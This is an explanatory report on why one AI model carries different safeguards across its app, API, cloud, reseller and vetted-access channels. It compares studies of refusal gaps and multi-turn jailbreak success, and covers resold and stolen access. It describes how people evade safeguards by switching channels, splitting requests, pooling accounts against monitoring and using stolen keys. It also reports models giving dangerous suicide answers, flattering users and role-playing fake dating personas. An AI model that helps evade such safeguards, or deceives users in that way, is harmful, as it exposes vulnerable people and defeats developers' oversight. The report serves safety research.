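# When one AI model has stronger safeguards on some access channels than on others

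## How can one AI model have different safeguards on different channels?

A company that develops a large language model, a program that answers written requests with text or computer code, usually offers it through several channels. People chat with the model in the company's own app. Businesses connect their software to it through an application programming interface (API). Cloud platforms sell access to their own customers, and other companies build the model into products under their own names. Safeguards against harmful use differ between channels because only some safeguards are part of the model. The others are filters, instructions, account rules and human reviewers around it, and someone has to decide whether to add them to each channel.

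Anthropic, for example, sells one underlying model as two products, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply to use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version also describes the pair as two configurations of one model. A request for working attack code can therefore fail on Fable and succeed on Mythos, although both have the same underlying capability.

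### The path of one harmful request

Suppose that a person wants a program that would break into a company's computers, and asks a model to write it.

Safeguards can include checks made before a person types anything. A consumer app usually requires a login, and some apps check the user's age. Before granting access with the loosest safeguards, a developer may also check who the applicant is and what the work is for. When a business offers a product through an API, the developer deals with that business and may know nothing about the people who use the product.

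Once the request arrives, a classifier can screen it. Classifiers are automated filters that look for prohibited content in requests or answers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's classifiers as Claude models, several of which run at once during a conversation, each checking for one kind of harm. The conversation can continue after a match. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that on Fable, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests.

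The model reads the request together with a system prompt, which contains the instructions that a product's operator gives it before the user's message. A bank's customer-service assistant, for example, might be told to discuss only banking. Anthropic can also add to these instructions mid-conversation. If a classifier detects an apparent attempt to produce malware, Anthropic inserts text that steers the answer away from producing it.

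The next safeguard is trained-in refusal, which the developer instils by training the model to decline harmful requests. The model can also learn responses that fall between full help and outright refusal. For example, Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, an organisation that provides online crisis support, so that Claude would learn to respond with care in conversations about self-harm and not simply turn the person away. Because training instils only a tendency to refuse, a request that fails in one wording may succeed in another.

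A classifier can check the answer as well as the request. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sometimes holds an answer back while it runs further checks. OpenAI's *Safety checks* tells API customers that the text starts to appear if the check passes, and that the user sees none of it if the check fails. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes extra checks of this kind in ChatGPT, the API and the company's coding tool, Codex.

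Account monitoring works over a longer period. A would-be intruder might split the program into twenty harmless-looking pieces, and a filter that sees one piece at a time would probably let them all through. Anthropic therefore summarises individual interactions and looks for patterns across the summaries. When an organisation's API requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI returns errors and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model. OpenAI can also block a single end user if the business attaches an identifier for that user to each request. It recommends these identifiers but does not require them, and Anthropic also lets the business decide whether to pass them on. Without them, the AI company may have to choose between cutting off all of the business's customers and blocking nobody.

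Of these protections, only trained-in refusal is present wherever the model is used, and only as long as nobody retrains the model. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), which tested four chatbots against the harms listed in a Canadian bill, makes the same distinction. Every product inherits the safety that training put into the model. Classifiers, system prompts and age checks are runtime safeguards, which a developer or its customer adds around the model while it runs, and a product may lack them.

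A developer can still decide to attach a runtime safeguard to every channel. Anthropic does this for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. The rules in Anthropic's *Covered Models* include automated review of traffic and, by default, storage of requests and answers for at least 30 days, and "these policies follow the model" onto other companies' clouds. Such rules work only if Anthropic and the platforms carry them out, whereas trained-in refusal needs nobody's cooperation. OpenAI, by contrast, tells API customers in *Cybersecurity checks* that their cybersecurity safeguards differ from those in Codex, though it does not say whether either set is stronger.

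### The channels and who protects them

Seven kinds of channel matter for what follows.

- A consumer app is the developer's own product for the public, such as ChatGPT. Steel and colleagues treat it as the full deployment, with every runtime safeguard the developer has chosen to add.
- The developer's own API gives businesses and programmers the model with what Steel and colleagues describe as the thinnest runtime layer, and often an optional one.
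- A cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry, offers models from several developers to the platform's own customers. One platform can hold two routes to the same model: AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, sells Claude Fable 5.1 both through Bedrock and through a service named Claude Platform on AWS, where data retention works as Anthropic has it on its direct API.
- A partner product is another company's application with the model inside it. Its users may not know whose model answers them.
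- A reseller sells others access through accounts that it controls, with or without the developer's permission.
- A fine-tuning service trains the model further on a customer's own examples, and the customer then uses the altered version.
- Vetted access gives looser safeguards to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

Access channels can be combined. For example, a partner's product may run on a cloud platform, so a request passes through three companies before the user gets an answer, and each company may assume that another is monitoring requests.

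The table lists who operates each safeguard. "Undisclosed" marks points that OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS and Vercel don't specify in their guidance to customers. Vercel passes its customers' requests on to other companies' models.

| Channel | Trained-in refusal | System prompt | Classifiers | Monitoring and bans | Identity checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, for each account | Developer: login, sometimes age |
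| Developer's own API | Developer | Business customer | Developer; the customer can add more | Developer, for each organisation; for each end user only with identifiers | Business customer, for its own users |
| Cloud platform | Developer | Business customer | Anthropic for its Covered Models; otherwise undisclosed | Anthropic for its Covered Models, in some cases with the customer reviewing alerts; otherwise undisclosed | Undisclosed |
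| Partner product | Developer | Partner | Developer, behind the product; the partner's own are undisclosed | Developer watches the partner's account, partner watches its users | Partner; extent undisclosed |
| Reseller | Developer | Reseller or its customer | Developer, behind the reseller; the reseller's own are undisclosed | Developer watches the reseller's account; Vercel lets customers attach end-user identifiers | Undisclosed |
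| Fine-tuning service | Developer, but the customer's training can change it | Business customer | Developer; OpenAI also runs safety checks on fine-tuned models | As on the API | As on the API |
| Vetted access | Developer | Depends on the product | Developer, with some blocks lifted | Developer; extent partly undisclosed | Developer, before access begins |

Even the filled cells are incomplete. OpenAI refers to thresholds of suspicious activity without giving them. Vercel explains how a customer can attach an identifier, but that doesn't show how many customers do. The largest gap is in what is known about the businesses' own safeguards. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out that many of a consumer app's guardrails may be absent when a business uses the model through an API, where the business becomes responsible for safety. They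 found little or no published research on how widely or how well businesses do this. A cell that reads "partner" may therefore describe a business with a careful team of reviewers or one with no safeguards.

### Weakest-channel arbitrage

If the channels differ, a person whom one of them refuses has a reason to try another. Weakest-channel arbitrage means choosing, among the channels that offer the same model, the one whose safeguards least hinder a harmful use. It requires three things:

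1. The channels offer the same capability, or nearly the same.
2. Their protection against the harmful use is unequal.
3. Moving costs the person less than the expected gain.

The capability condition is hard to verify because you can't tell from a product's name which model is answering. When Steel and colleagues compared ChatGPT's app with OpenAI's API, the app mostly served a smaller model than the one they had tested through the API, and sometimes a stronger one. They could not tell how much of the difference in refusals came from the app's safeguards and how much from the model. Similarly, a person who gets a substitute answer from Opus 4.8 has not obtained the capability that Fable's classifiers protect. But a model with "nearly the same" capability can be close enough that, for many purposes, an intruder would hardly notice the difference. On Anthropic's own test of 1,829 known software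 vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off rediscovered 81.3%.

A line of algebra makes the cost condition more exact. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the chance of getting the harmful answer on the strict channel and *p*<sub>B</sub> the chance on the lax one. Let *V* be what the answer is worth to the person, and *c* the cost of moving, which includes money, time and the added risk of being caught. Moving pays when

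(*p*<sub>B</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub>) × *V* > *c*.

With invented numbers, if moving to another channel raises the chance of getting an answer from 5% to 50%, it is worthwhile whenever the burden of moving, *c*, is less than 45% of the answer's value, *V*. A developer can reduce the gain from moving by protecting the channels more equally, or raise *c* by checking identities. Both measures affect some people more than others. A bored teenager may give up at the first form, while a criminal group that expects a large ransom has a high *V* and will tolerate a high *c*. Stealing an account also changes the calculation, because the account has already passed the checks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports misuse through business customers' stolen credentials, and adds that such theft is hard to detect without monitoring.

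Fable and Mythos meet the conditions on capability and unequal protection by design, so the remaining question is how hard it is to get access to Mythos. That depends on the route. Help Net Security reports that Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through a product called Claude Security without joining the vetting programme. This may not be a hole in the safeguards, because Claude Security is built to scan code for vulnerabilities and track repairs, and it may let users do much less than they could in free conversation with the model. Finding out would require testing the product, not just knowing which model it uses.

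Two other ways around a refusal resemble arbitrage. One is jailbreaking, which means staying on the same channel and getting past its safeguards, for instance by disguising the purpose of the request. The other is switching to a different company's model or to an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone can run and change without the developer's involvement. People combine all three, but the remedies differ. A better classifier on the consumer app makes jailbreaking harder there but doesn't change the API. Equal protection on all of one company's channels doesn't stop people from switching to a competitor's model, which can be much easier to attack. In tests by Steel and colleagues, the same attacks succeeded in 2% of runs on one of Anthropic's models and in 62% on Google's Gemini, both reached by API.

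### Why developers do not protect every channel alike

One good reason to vary safeguards by channel is that different people use each one. Children and people in distress use consumer apps. Strauss and colleagues mention lawsuits against Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots, over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Age checks and special handling of conversations about suicide make sense in that kind of app but very little sense in a program that sorts invoices.

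Arbitrage is also a smaller worry here than in cybersecurity, because a teenager in distress is not usually looking for the channel with the weakest protection. The danger is that the teenager reaches a weakly protected channel by accident, through a partner product whose maker added no protections of its own. This is not arbitrage, but the harm results from the same difference in safeguards between channels.

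Businesses give a different reason, which is that they have their own controls and legal duties. Banks already monitor their staff. Law firms and drug companies hold documents that outsiders may not read, so they may be unable to let a developer store every request for its own reviewers. Under the arrangement that Anthropic worked out with more than 100 customers, automated systems look for misuse, the customer can keep the data in its own cloud account, and the customer's staff can review the alerts. Similarly, OpenAI does not retain some organisations' data but adds checks on their individual requests. In both cases the safeguards take a different form, which does not necessarily make them weaker. However, Anthropic's arrangement relies on the customer's honesty, because alerts about a firm's traffic go to that firm.

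Security and biology professionals need answers that a developer has good reason to keep from the general public. Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks, as well as penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. Specialists and intruders send a classifier much the same words, so letting both through helps intruders, while blocking both leaves the people who repair systems without help. When Anthropic launched the first Fable in June 2026, it acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with safeguards it calls equally robust.

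Better classifiers reduce the problem but don't remove it, because a request may not show whether the user has permission to attack a system. This is why there is a separate channel for people whose work the developer has checked. The channel helps only if access stays with those people, and OpenAI keeps its approvals narrow for this or a similar reason. Each approval covers a particular person or service, project, model and product. In workspaces managed by an organisation, OpenAI also forbids approved users from extending their access to customers or third parties.

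## Does the same model refuse less on some channels than on others?

Sometimes it does, and for some dangerous questions the difference is large. Researchers who sent the same requests to an app and an API have more often found fewer refusals on the API, but several results show fewer refusals on the app. In most of the tests, the researchers could not be sure that the same model was answering on both channels.

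### Questions about suicide

*Suicide-Related Responses from AI Chatbots through Consumer-Facing Interfaces and APIs* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest gap between app and API. In February and March 2026, the researchers tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama on 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had sorted into five levels of risk. They asked each chatbot every question 100 times through the public app and 100 times through the API. A language-model classifier then labelled each of the 30,000 answers as direct or not.

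Of the answers given through the APIs, 77.4% were direct, compared with 62.2% through the apps. For high-risk questions, the figures were 80.1% and 48.4%. For very-high-risk questions, they were 24.8% and 4.6%, so a direct answer was about five times as likely through an API as through an app.

Some direct answers are helpful. Cantor and colleagues counted an answer as direct if it gave specific information or guidance on the question, which excluded refusals, referrals to a crisis service and general safety language. Someone who asks which warning signs to look for in a friend should get a direct answer, because a hotline number alone isn't much use to them. The 15-point gap over all questions therefore mixes useful information that the apps withhold with dangerous information that the APIs give out. The gap on very-high-risk questions is more worrying, because those are the questions where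 most people would want the model to hold back.

Claude had the highest share of direct answers of the five models, 78.1% over both channels. Yet of the chatbots that Steel and colleagues tried to push into harmful answers, Claude was the hardest to push when they used the API. The two teams may have tested different versions, but readiness to discuss suicide evidently differs from readiness to give dangerous help.

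Cantor and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 0.09 for the apps compared with the APIs, which looks like a much larger gap than 62.2% against 77.4%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a ratio of 0.09 doesn't mean that app users got a tenth as many direct answers. The raw percentages give odds of about 1.65 for the apps and 3.42 for the APIs, a ratio of 0.48. The published ratio comes from a statistical model that accounts for the question's risk level and the AI model, which probably explains most of the difference between 0.48 and 0.09. If an easy question gets a direct answer nearly every time on both channels, it narrows the gap between the raw percentages but shows little about how the channels differ.

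The confidence interval around the ratio is narrow, from 0.08 to 0.10, because there are so many answers, but they come from only 30 questions. Repeating a question improves the estimate for that question but doesn't show how the channels would treat a different one.

### What counts as a refusal?

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) looked beyond suicide to a wider range of subjects. During one week in October 2025, they put 100 statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once through the API and once through the website. The statements covered religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality, and miscellaneous topics such as violence, drugs and crime. Judges decided which of the two answers to each statement was more moderated, meaning roughly more filtered or evasive.

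The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, and two of the researchers working together. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge found one channel more moderated. The remaining pairs were ties.

| Judge | Gemini: website more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: website more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
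| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |
| Two researchers | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |

GPT-4o's figures are shares of answer pairs, excluding pairs in which both answers were equally guarded, although the paper's abstract presents them as the share of answers that were moderated.

All three judges lean the same way, but they agree on very little else. A standard measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

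κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which two judges agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. For moderation, kappa lay between 0.04 and 0.28 for every pair of judges. On ChatGPT's answers, Claude Haiku and the researchers chose the same label only 14% of the time.

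For example, an answer about depictions of the prophet Muhammad might give the history but open with a warning about religious sensitivities. One judge might regard the warning as moderation and another as sensible context. Answers that mixed information with caution made up 54% of the sharpest disagreements, and answers that dealt with the question indirectly made up another 43%.

The researchers found uneven moderation in only 14 of 200 pairs, with the website more moderated in nine and the API more moderated in five. A split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about two times in five. For Gemini, a split at least as lopsided as GPT-4o's 18 to 9 would occur by chance about one time in eight. Only Claude Haiku's judgments showed a gap clearly too large for chance, and its results for ChatGPT were the furthest from the human judges' results.

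Lipphardt and colleagues also used a classifier they had trained to recognise moderation in single answers. It flagged 86% of ChatGPT's website answers and 26% of its API answers, but 78% of Gemini's website answers and 89% of its API answers. Both models wrote longer answers on the channel where more were flagged. ChatGPT's were about twice as long on its website, and Gemini's were about a third longer through the API. Long answers have more room for caveats, so this classifier may partly be measuring length. Length can't explain Claude Haiku's result for Gemini, however, because Gemini's website answers were shorter than its API answers.

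The statements on violence, drugs and crime are the closest to serious misuse. In GPT-4o's assessment, Gemini's API was the more moderated channel for these statements, but there are only 20 of them, so this is weak evidence at most.

### Attacks over many turns

Single questions are a weak test of how a model responds to someone who keeps trying. Steel and colleagues ran 420 conversations, 60 for each product on each channel. In each one, another language model had up to 20 turns to work from an innocent opening towards a harmful request. A conversation counted as a success if a separate judge model rated an answer as full compliance.

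| Product | Model behind the API | Success by API | Model behind the app | Success in the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-5.3-chat | 62% | GPT-5.3-mini (93%), GPT-5.5 (7%) | 38% |
| Gemini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 62% | Gemini 3.5 Flash (60%), 3.1 Flash-Lite (40%) | 67% |
| Claude | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% |
| Meta AI | No public API | – | Not disclosed | 5% |

ChatGPT's 24-point gap may come from the smaller model that usually answered in the app rather than from the app's safeguards. A smaller model may refuse more often, but it may also write worse answers. The judge scored each answer on how specific and convincing it was, so a vague attempt at a harmful answer could count as a failed attack even if the model didn't refuse. The gap also varied by type of harm, and for one of the six types the attack succeeded in every run on both channels.

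The attacks succeeded in 67% of runs in Gemini's app and 62% through its API, a difference of three runs, which is well within chance. Claude offers the fairest comparison because the same model, Haiku 4.5, answered on both channels. The attacks on it succeeded once in 60 runs through the API and four times in the app, which is also too small a difference to interpret. Claude's trained-in refusal was strong enough to leave the app's runtime safeguards few of these attacks to block.

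Meta AI reached a similar rate, but through a classifier that blocked the conversation in 87% of runs before the model could comply. Most of the blocks came at the harmless opening messages, which suggests that ordinary users would be blocked too.

A chatbot can also offer a crisis line without refusing the request. Chatbots mentioned a crisis line in 49 of the 84 runs about self-harm, and in three of those 49 they still produced the harmful content. A test that counted referrals as refusals would have scored those three runs as safe.

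### Where the API is stricter, or the gap disappears

The API has not always been the freer channel. In 2024 Proof News asked Claude whether climate change is a hoax. The chatbot's answer rejected the idea outright, while the API's answer took no position and claimed that there were reasonable arguments on several sides. The API's answer was both more evasive and less accurate. In the same period, Anthropic and Meta told Proof News that they had not extended their chatbots' election safeguards to their APIs. Those models are long out of date, but they show that differences between channels are not new.

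In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate the scientific credibility, from 0 to 100, of an ethnonationalist argument that borrows the vocabulary of evolutionary biology. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the website but gave a score of 25 in all 20 runs through the API. But GPT-5.1 Chat sometimes refused through the API, in 6 of 20 runs in November 2025 and 3 of 20 in February 2026.

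The scores also weren't consistently higher on one channel. GPT-4.1 gave the argument an average of 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the website, while Gemini 3 Pro gave it 15.0 and 35.7. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast scored it at 75 through the API but returned zero in 13 of 15 runs on the website, with no explanation. Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a malfunction rather than a judgement. Credibility scores are only loosely related to refusals, but these results cast doubt on a general rule that websites are stricter.

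Researchers can remove a developer's runtime safeguards altogether by running an open-weight model themselves. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent sensitive statements to DeepSeek V3 through the company's API and to a copy on their own servers. The API gave evasive or heavily qualified answers 26.8% of the time, against 23.2% for the local copy. Outright refusals were rare on both, at 3.5% for the API and 4% for the local copy. The paper's abstract and conclusion report that the local copy moderated more, but the figures in its results section indicate that the API did.

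If the results section is right, most of DeepSeek's moderation comes from the model itself, and the company's API adds only a little on average. The difference is larger on particular subjects. On statements about religion chosen for China, the API moderated 41.4% of answers and the local copy moderated about 24%.

A model can also protect people in ways other than refusing. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, gave four models an account of an injury after a fight and collected 30 answers from each model on each of three channels. Through the API and in the text app, every answer told the person to get medical care. In the voice app, Claude and Gemini each did so in 25 of 30 answers, GPT in 21 and Grok in 10. But none of the 120 API answers asked whether the person was safe or hurt, while Claude asked in 22 of 30 voice answers and 23 of 30 text answers.

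Which channel protected the person least therefore depends on which protection one counts. Other differences also make the channels harder to compare. For Gemini, GPT and Grok, Lee and colleagues tested different models through the API than through the apps. Claude's API doesn't accept audio, so Claude received a transcript with measurements of the speaker's voice. A length limit also cut off 8 of GPT's 30 API answers, which could have removed a question at the end.

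*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) came closer to holding the model constant. It compared GPT-5.3 Instant on ChatGPT's website with the version of the same model on OpenAI's API. The researchers drew 401 questions from two multiple-choice benchmarks: BBQ, which tests for social bias, and SafetyBench, which tests judgement about safety. They asked each question three times on each channel, with web search on and off.

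Without search, the website was slightly less accurate than the other channel, scoring 79.1% against 81.9% on BBQ and 85.9% against 88.5% on SafetyBench. With search, the website was more accurate on SafetyBench, at 84.4% against 80.6%. Six of the 4,812 answers were refusals. They came from four questions, only one of which drew a refusal on both channels. These results suggest that accidental differences are small when the named model is the same, but they are a weak test of refusals, since multiple-choice questions about safety rarely give a model anything to refuse.

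### What else differs between an app and an API

A "channel" in these studies includes many variables, so a researcher who asks the same question in an app and through an API may have changed half a dozen things at once.

The model itself is the most important of them. Even two models with nearly the same name can behave differently. During the audit by Steel and colleagues, Google replaced one version of Gemini Flash with the next, and the overall success rate of attacks through the API changed little, from 58% to 62%. But success on self-harm fell from 10 of 12 runs to 4 of 12, while success on cyberbullying rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. If the app had received the new version a week before the API, a comparison of the two that week would have found large differences in opposite directions, caused by the model version rather than the channel.

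A gap between channels in one model generation may also disappear in the next. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) discusses an earlier audit of flattery by ChatGPT. In that audit, the average intensity of GPT-4o's flattery was 1.98 through the API and 1.66 in the app. For GPT-5, the averages were 0.77 and 0.78. The audit reported no statistical test of either difference.

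A model's behaviour can change over time even when its name stays the same. The audit *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared its own October results for GPT-5 through the API with results that another project had collected in mid-August, and found that the balance between good and bad behaviour had completely reversed. Scarso and colleagues saw Grok 4's website scores for the pseudo-scientific argument jump from an erratic average of 33 to a steady 71 within two weeks, while its API scores stayed at about 25. xAI, the company behind Grok, published no explanation. Comparing an app in one month with an API in the next therefore can't show whether a difference comes from the channel or from a change over time.

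The system prompt usually differs too. In *Dual Standards*, the researchers gave the API a one-line system prompt. On the website, they pasted the same line before each statement, so the model received it as part of the user's message, in addition to whatever instructions the app already contained.

Default settings also matter. Scarso and colleagues set temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, to zero for the API but could not set it on the websites. Some of the extra variation on the websites may come from that difference alone. On SafetyBench, turning web search on or off changed which channel was more accurate, so a study that tested only one search setting would have missed that change.

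Studies don't always use the developer's own API, either. Steel and colleagues reached every API through OpenRouter, a broker that passes requests on to many companies' models. They argue this is realistic because many third-party products use the same route. Scarso and colleagues started with OpenRouter but stopped using it when scores differed from those on the developers' own APIs by up to 10 points out of 100. The broker may therefore cause some of the gap between an app and an API.

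Even tests of "the app" can involve different models and login states. Encarnación and colleagues used ChatGPT's website without logging in and report that the default model was GPT-5.3 Instant. Steel and colleagues logged in with a free account and mostly got GPT-5.3-mini. Logged-in accounts may also draw on earlier conversations, so a refusal in one test can affect the next.

A single answer is a poor guide to what a model will do. Steel and colleagues attacked each target up to three times on each channel, and in 27% of cases (50% for Gemini) the attack succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Some of this variation came from the attacking model, which wrote new messages each time. Still, a researcher who tried each attack only once on each channel would see many differences that the channel didn't cause.

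### How to isolate the channel

A clean test would change the safeguards and leave everything else alone. Ideally, the developer would let researchers build up from the bare model to the finished app one layer at a time:

1. the model through the API with no system prompt
2. the same model with the app's system prompt
3. the same again, with the app's default settings and search
4. the same again, with the app's classifiers
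5. the app itself, used from a new account.

The same version of the model would answer at every step, which the developer would confirm from its own records. If harmful answers fell from 40% to 35% at step 2 and from 35% to 10% at step 4, the classifiers would account for most of the drop. The layers can interact, so researchers would need to repeat some steps in a different order. For instance, a classifier may look less useful if the system prompt has already stopped most of the answers it would have caught.

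Outsiders can normally test only the first and last steps, because they don't have the app's system prompt and classifiers. If the model is open-weight, they can at least run the published weights themselves. If it is closed, they have to rely on the app to report the model name correctly, and discard any runs where it reports a different model.

A switch of model can itself be a safeguard, as it is on Anthropic's Fable, so a study that discarded the substitute model's answers would leave out the protection it set out to measure. Researchers should therefore report both the gap between the channels as users find them and the gap with the model held constant. The first is the one that matters to a person looking for an easier channel, provided that the channels offer similar capability. The second helps the developer see which safeguard causes the difference.

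Researchers should choose test requests as carefully as they choose models, and include clearly harmful, borderline and harmless ones. *Dual Standards* had no harmless statements for comparison, as its authors acknowledge. Without them, one can't tell whether a channel is more cautious about harmful content in particular or about everything.

Researchers also have to decide how to divide a limited budget between more requests and more repeats. Let *d* be the difference between two channels in the chance of a harmful answer to a given request. If researchers test *n* requests and repeat each one *m* times on each channel, the variance of their estimate of the average *d* is roughly

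*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nm*),

where *B* is how much *d* varies from one request to another and *W* is the randomness between repeats. Extra repeats reduce only the second term, while extra requests reduce both. Thirty requests with 100 repeats cost as much as 300 requests with 10 repeats, but the larger set gives a better estimate of the average gap. The 100 repeats are better for finding rare failures on a particular request.

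Some repeat runs are necessary in any case, to measure how much answers vary within a single channel. Encarnación and colleagues compared the difference between channels with this variation. On BBQ without search, two API runs gave different answers 8.9% of the time, and two website runs did so 10% of the time. An API run and a website run differed 13% of the time, so changing the channel added about three points.

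For attacks over many turns, researchers could first replay an identical series of messages on both channels, which isolates the safeguards better because the attacker can't improvise. They could then let the attacker adapt to each answer, which is closer to actual misuse. In both versions, they should alternate between the channels hour by hour and repeat the whole test some weeks later to catch unannounced changes.

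The judges should not know which channel an answer came from, so the researchers would have to strip out the links and formatting that reveal it. The judges should score separately whether the model refused, whether the answer would help someone cause harm, and whether it offered protection such as a crisis line. Much of the disagreement in *Dual Standards* arose because one label covered both warnings and refusals. Specialists could then check a sample of the answers rated harmful, since a language model can mistake a confident answer for a workable one.

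None of the comparisons described here meets all of these conditions. The study of suicide questions has the most repeats and a large gap where it matters most, and that gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the study compared finished products, so it can't show which layer produced the gap.

### From a gap to misuse

If a clean test did find a large gap, it would show that a person could improve their chance of getting a harmful answer by changing channels. That improvement is the term *p*<sub>B</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub> in the cost condition for weakest-channel arbitrage. The test would not measure the answer's value to anyone or the cost of switching.

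It would also leave out the number of people who move. If *N* people meet a refusal on the strict channel and a share *q* of them try the lax one, the number of extra harmful answers, at one attempt each, is about

*N* × *q* × (*p*<sub>B</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub>).

Suppose one channel refuses 1,000 people and another channel's refusal rate is 20 percentage points lower. The gap produces two extra harmful answers if 1% of those people move to the second channel, and 60 if 30% do. The studies above estimate only the gap. We would need separate evidence to know whether tighter safeguards drive people to other channels, and even if they do, not every harmful answer leads to harm.

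The gap between channels also depends on how many times a user tries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a request succeeds 5% of the time on the strict channel and 25% on the lax one, and that each attempt is independent. After ten attempts, the chances of at least one success are about 40% and 94%, so the gap has grown from 20 percentage points to 54. After fifty, they are 92% and nearly 100%, and the user has little reason to switch to the lax channel. Real attempts are not independent, because a model may refuse the same request every time. Fifty harmful requests from one account may also attract the developer's attention, which a test of separate questions doesn't capture.

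The people affected also differ between studies. An extremist planning an attack has a motive to compare channels, so a gap can lead them to search for the weaker one. Someone in despair is more likely to encounter the API's behaviour by accident, in another company's app, than to look for it, so a gap of the same size can mean frequent exposure.

A small gap between channels doesn't prove that a model is safe, either. Steel and colleagues found little difference between app and API for either Gemini or Claude, although Gemini was far easier to attack. The two companies would look equally good if judged only by the gap. But a person with harmful aims doesn't need to leave Gemini's app for its API, because the app already gives the answer.

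In all of these studies, researchers or their software sent the requests, so none of the studies observed real users being refused. Showing that people exploit a gap would require finding users who were refused on one channel and then got the answer on another. Developers could look for such users in their records, but only where they can link a person's accounts across channels.

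## Who uses resold and stolen access, and which protections does it remove?

A developer can't link a person's accounts if that person uses accounts belonging to somebody else. Resellers and thieves supply this access to people who want a lower price, live where the developer doesn't offer its models, or want to stay anonymous. Using someone else's account removes the protections that depend on who the user is, but leaves most of those that depend on the request. Few of the users in published cases seem to have chosen this access to get fewer refusals from the model.

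### What the developer sees

Suppose that a developer bans a man who keeps asking for malware, and he then buys access from a reseller. The reseller forwards his requests through an account in its own name, or with an API key that somebody stole from a furniture company. (An API key is a string of characters that tells the developer which customer to bill.)

From then on, the developer sees only the reseller or the furniture company. The ban covers only the man's old account, so it doesn't stop him. If he lives in a country where the developer doesn't sell access, the reseller's server abroad hides that. The furniture company passed any identity check long ago, and its history of ordinary requests makes the account look trustworthy. If the developer notices the malware requests and closes the account, the furniture company loses access and the man buys another key.

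The model is the same, however, so its trained-in refusals still apply, and so do the classifiers on that route. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a May 2026 request for help with a grant application. The project aimed to find and test changes that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The platform had disguised its users' locations, but a classifier still blocked every exchange about the application.

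The classifiers that apply depend on whose account is used. Requests made with a key stolen from a cloud platform's customer still go through whatever filters run on that platform, but the thief or reseller now controls the system prompt.

In the cost condition for weakest-channel arbitrage, resale mainly lowers *c*, the cost of moving, because the user is less likely to be caught. Resale doesn't by itself make any one request more likely to succeed, but it can give the user more attempts. In the earlier example, where a request succeeds 5% of the time, making 30 attempts before a ban instead of 10 raises the chance of at least one success from about 40% to about 79%.

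Pooling accounts also weakens account monitoring. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes software that routes requests through many accounts behind one connection, which can hide one person's pattern of requests from safety monitoring. This hides a rare attacker among harmless customers much better than it hides a large number of attackers. Suppose a developer investigates any account that makes ten suspicious requests in a week. A customer who makes 40 from his own account would be investigated, but in a pool of 20 accounts, each might carry only two of his requests. If 30 customers each make 40 suspicious requests, however, each account carries 60, and the developer may close the whole pool.

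Some misuse is visible only at the account level. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that used resellers to run more than 4,700 fake personas on its dating apps. During two weeks in April 2026, the personas talked with at least 25,000 people. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and nothing in it showed that the other person was paying to talk to what they thought was a human. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which people disclosed serious illness. A developer could detect the fraud only by looking across all the studio's accounts, which the studio kept changing through its resellers.

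Buyers lose some protection of their own. Okta's *Free tokens for sale*, an August 2026 study by a company that sells login security, points out that the reseller can read every request and may leak or sell it. The reseller may also supply a cheaper model than it advertises. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold discounted "Claude" but passed customers' requests to a different model, so those customers weren't bypassing Claude's safeguards. The group also stole their real Claude credentials to sell to other resellers.

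### How large is the trade?

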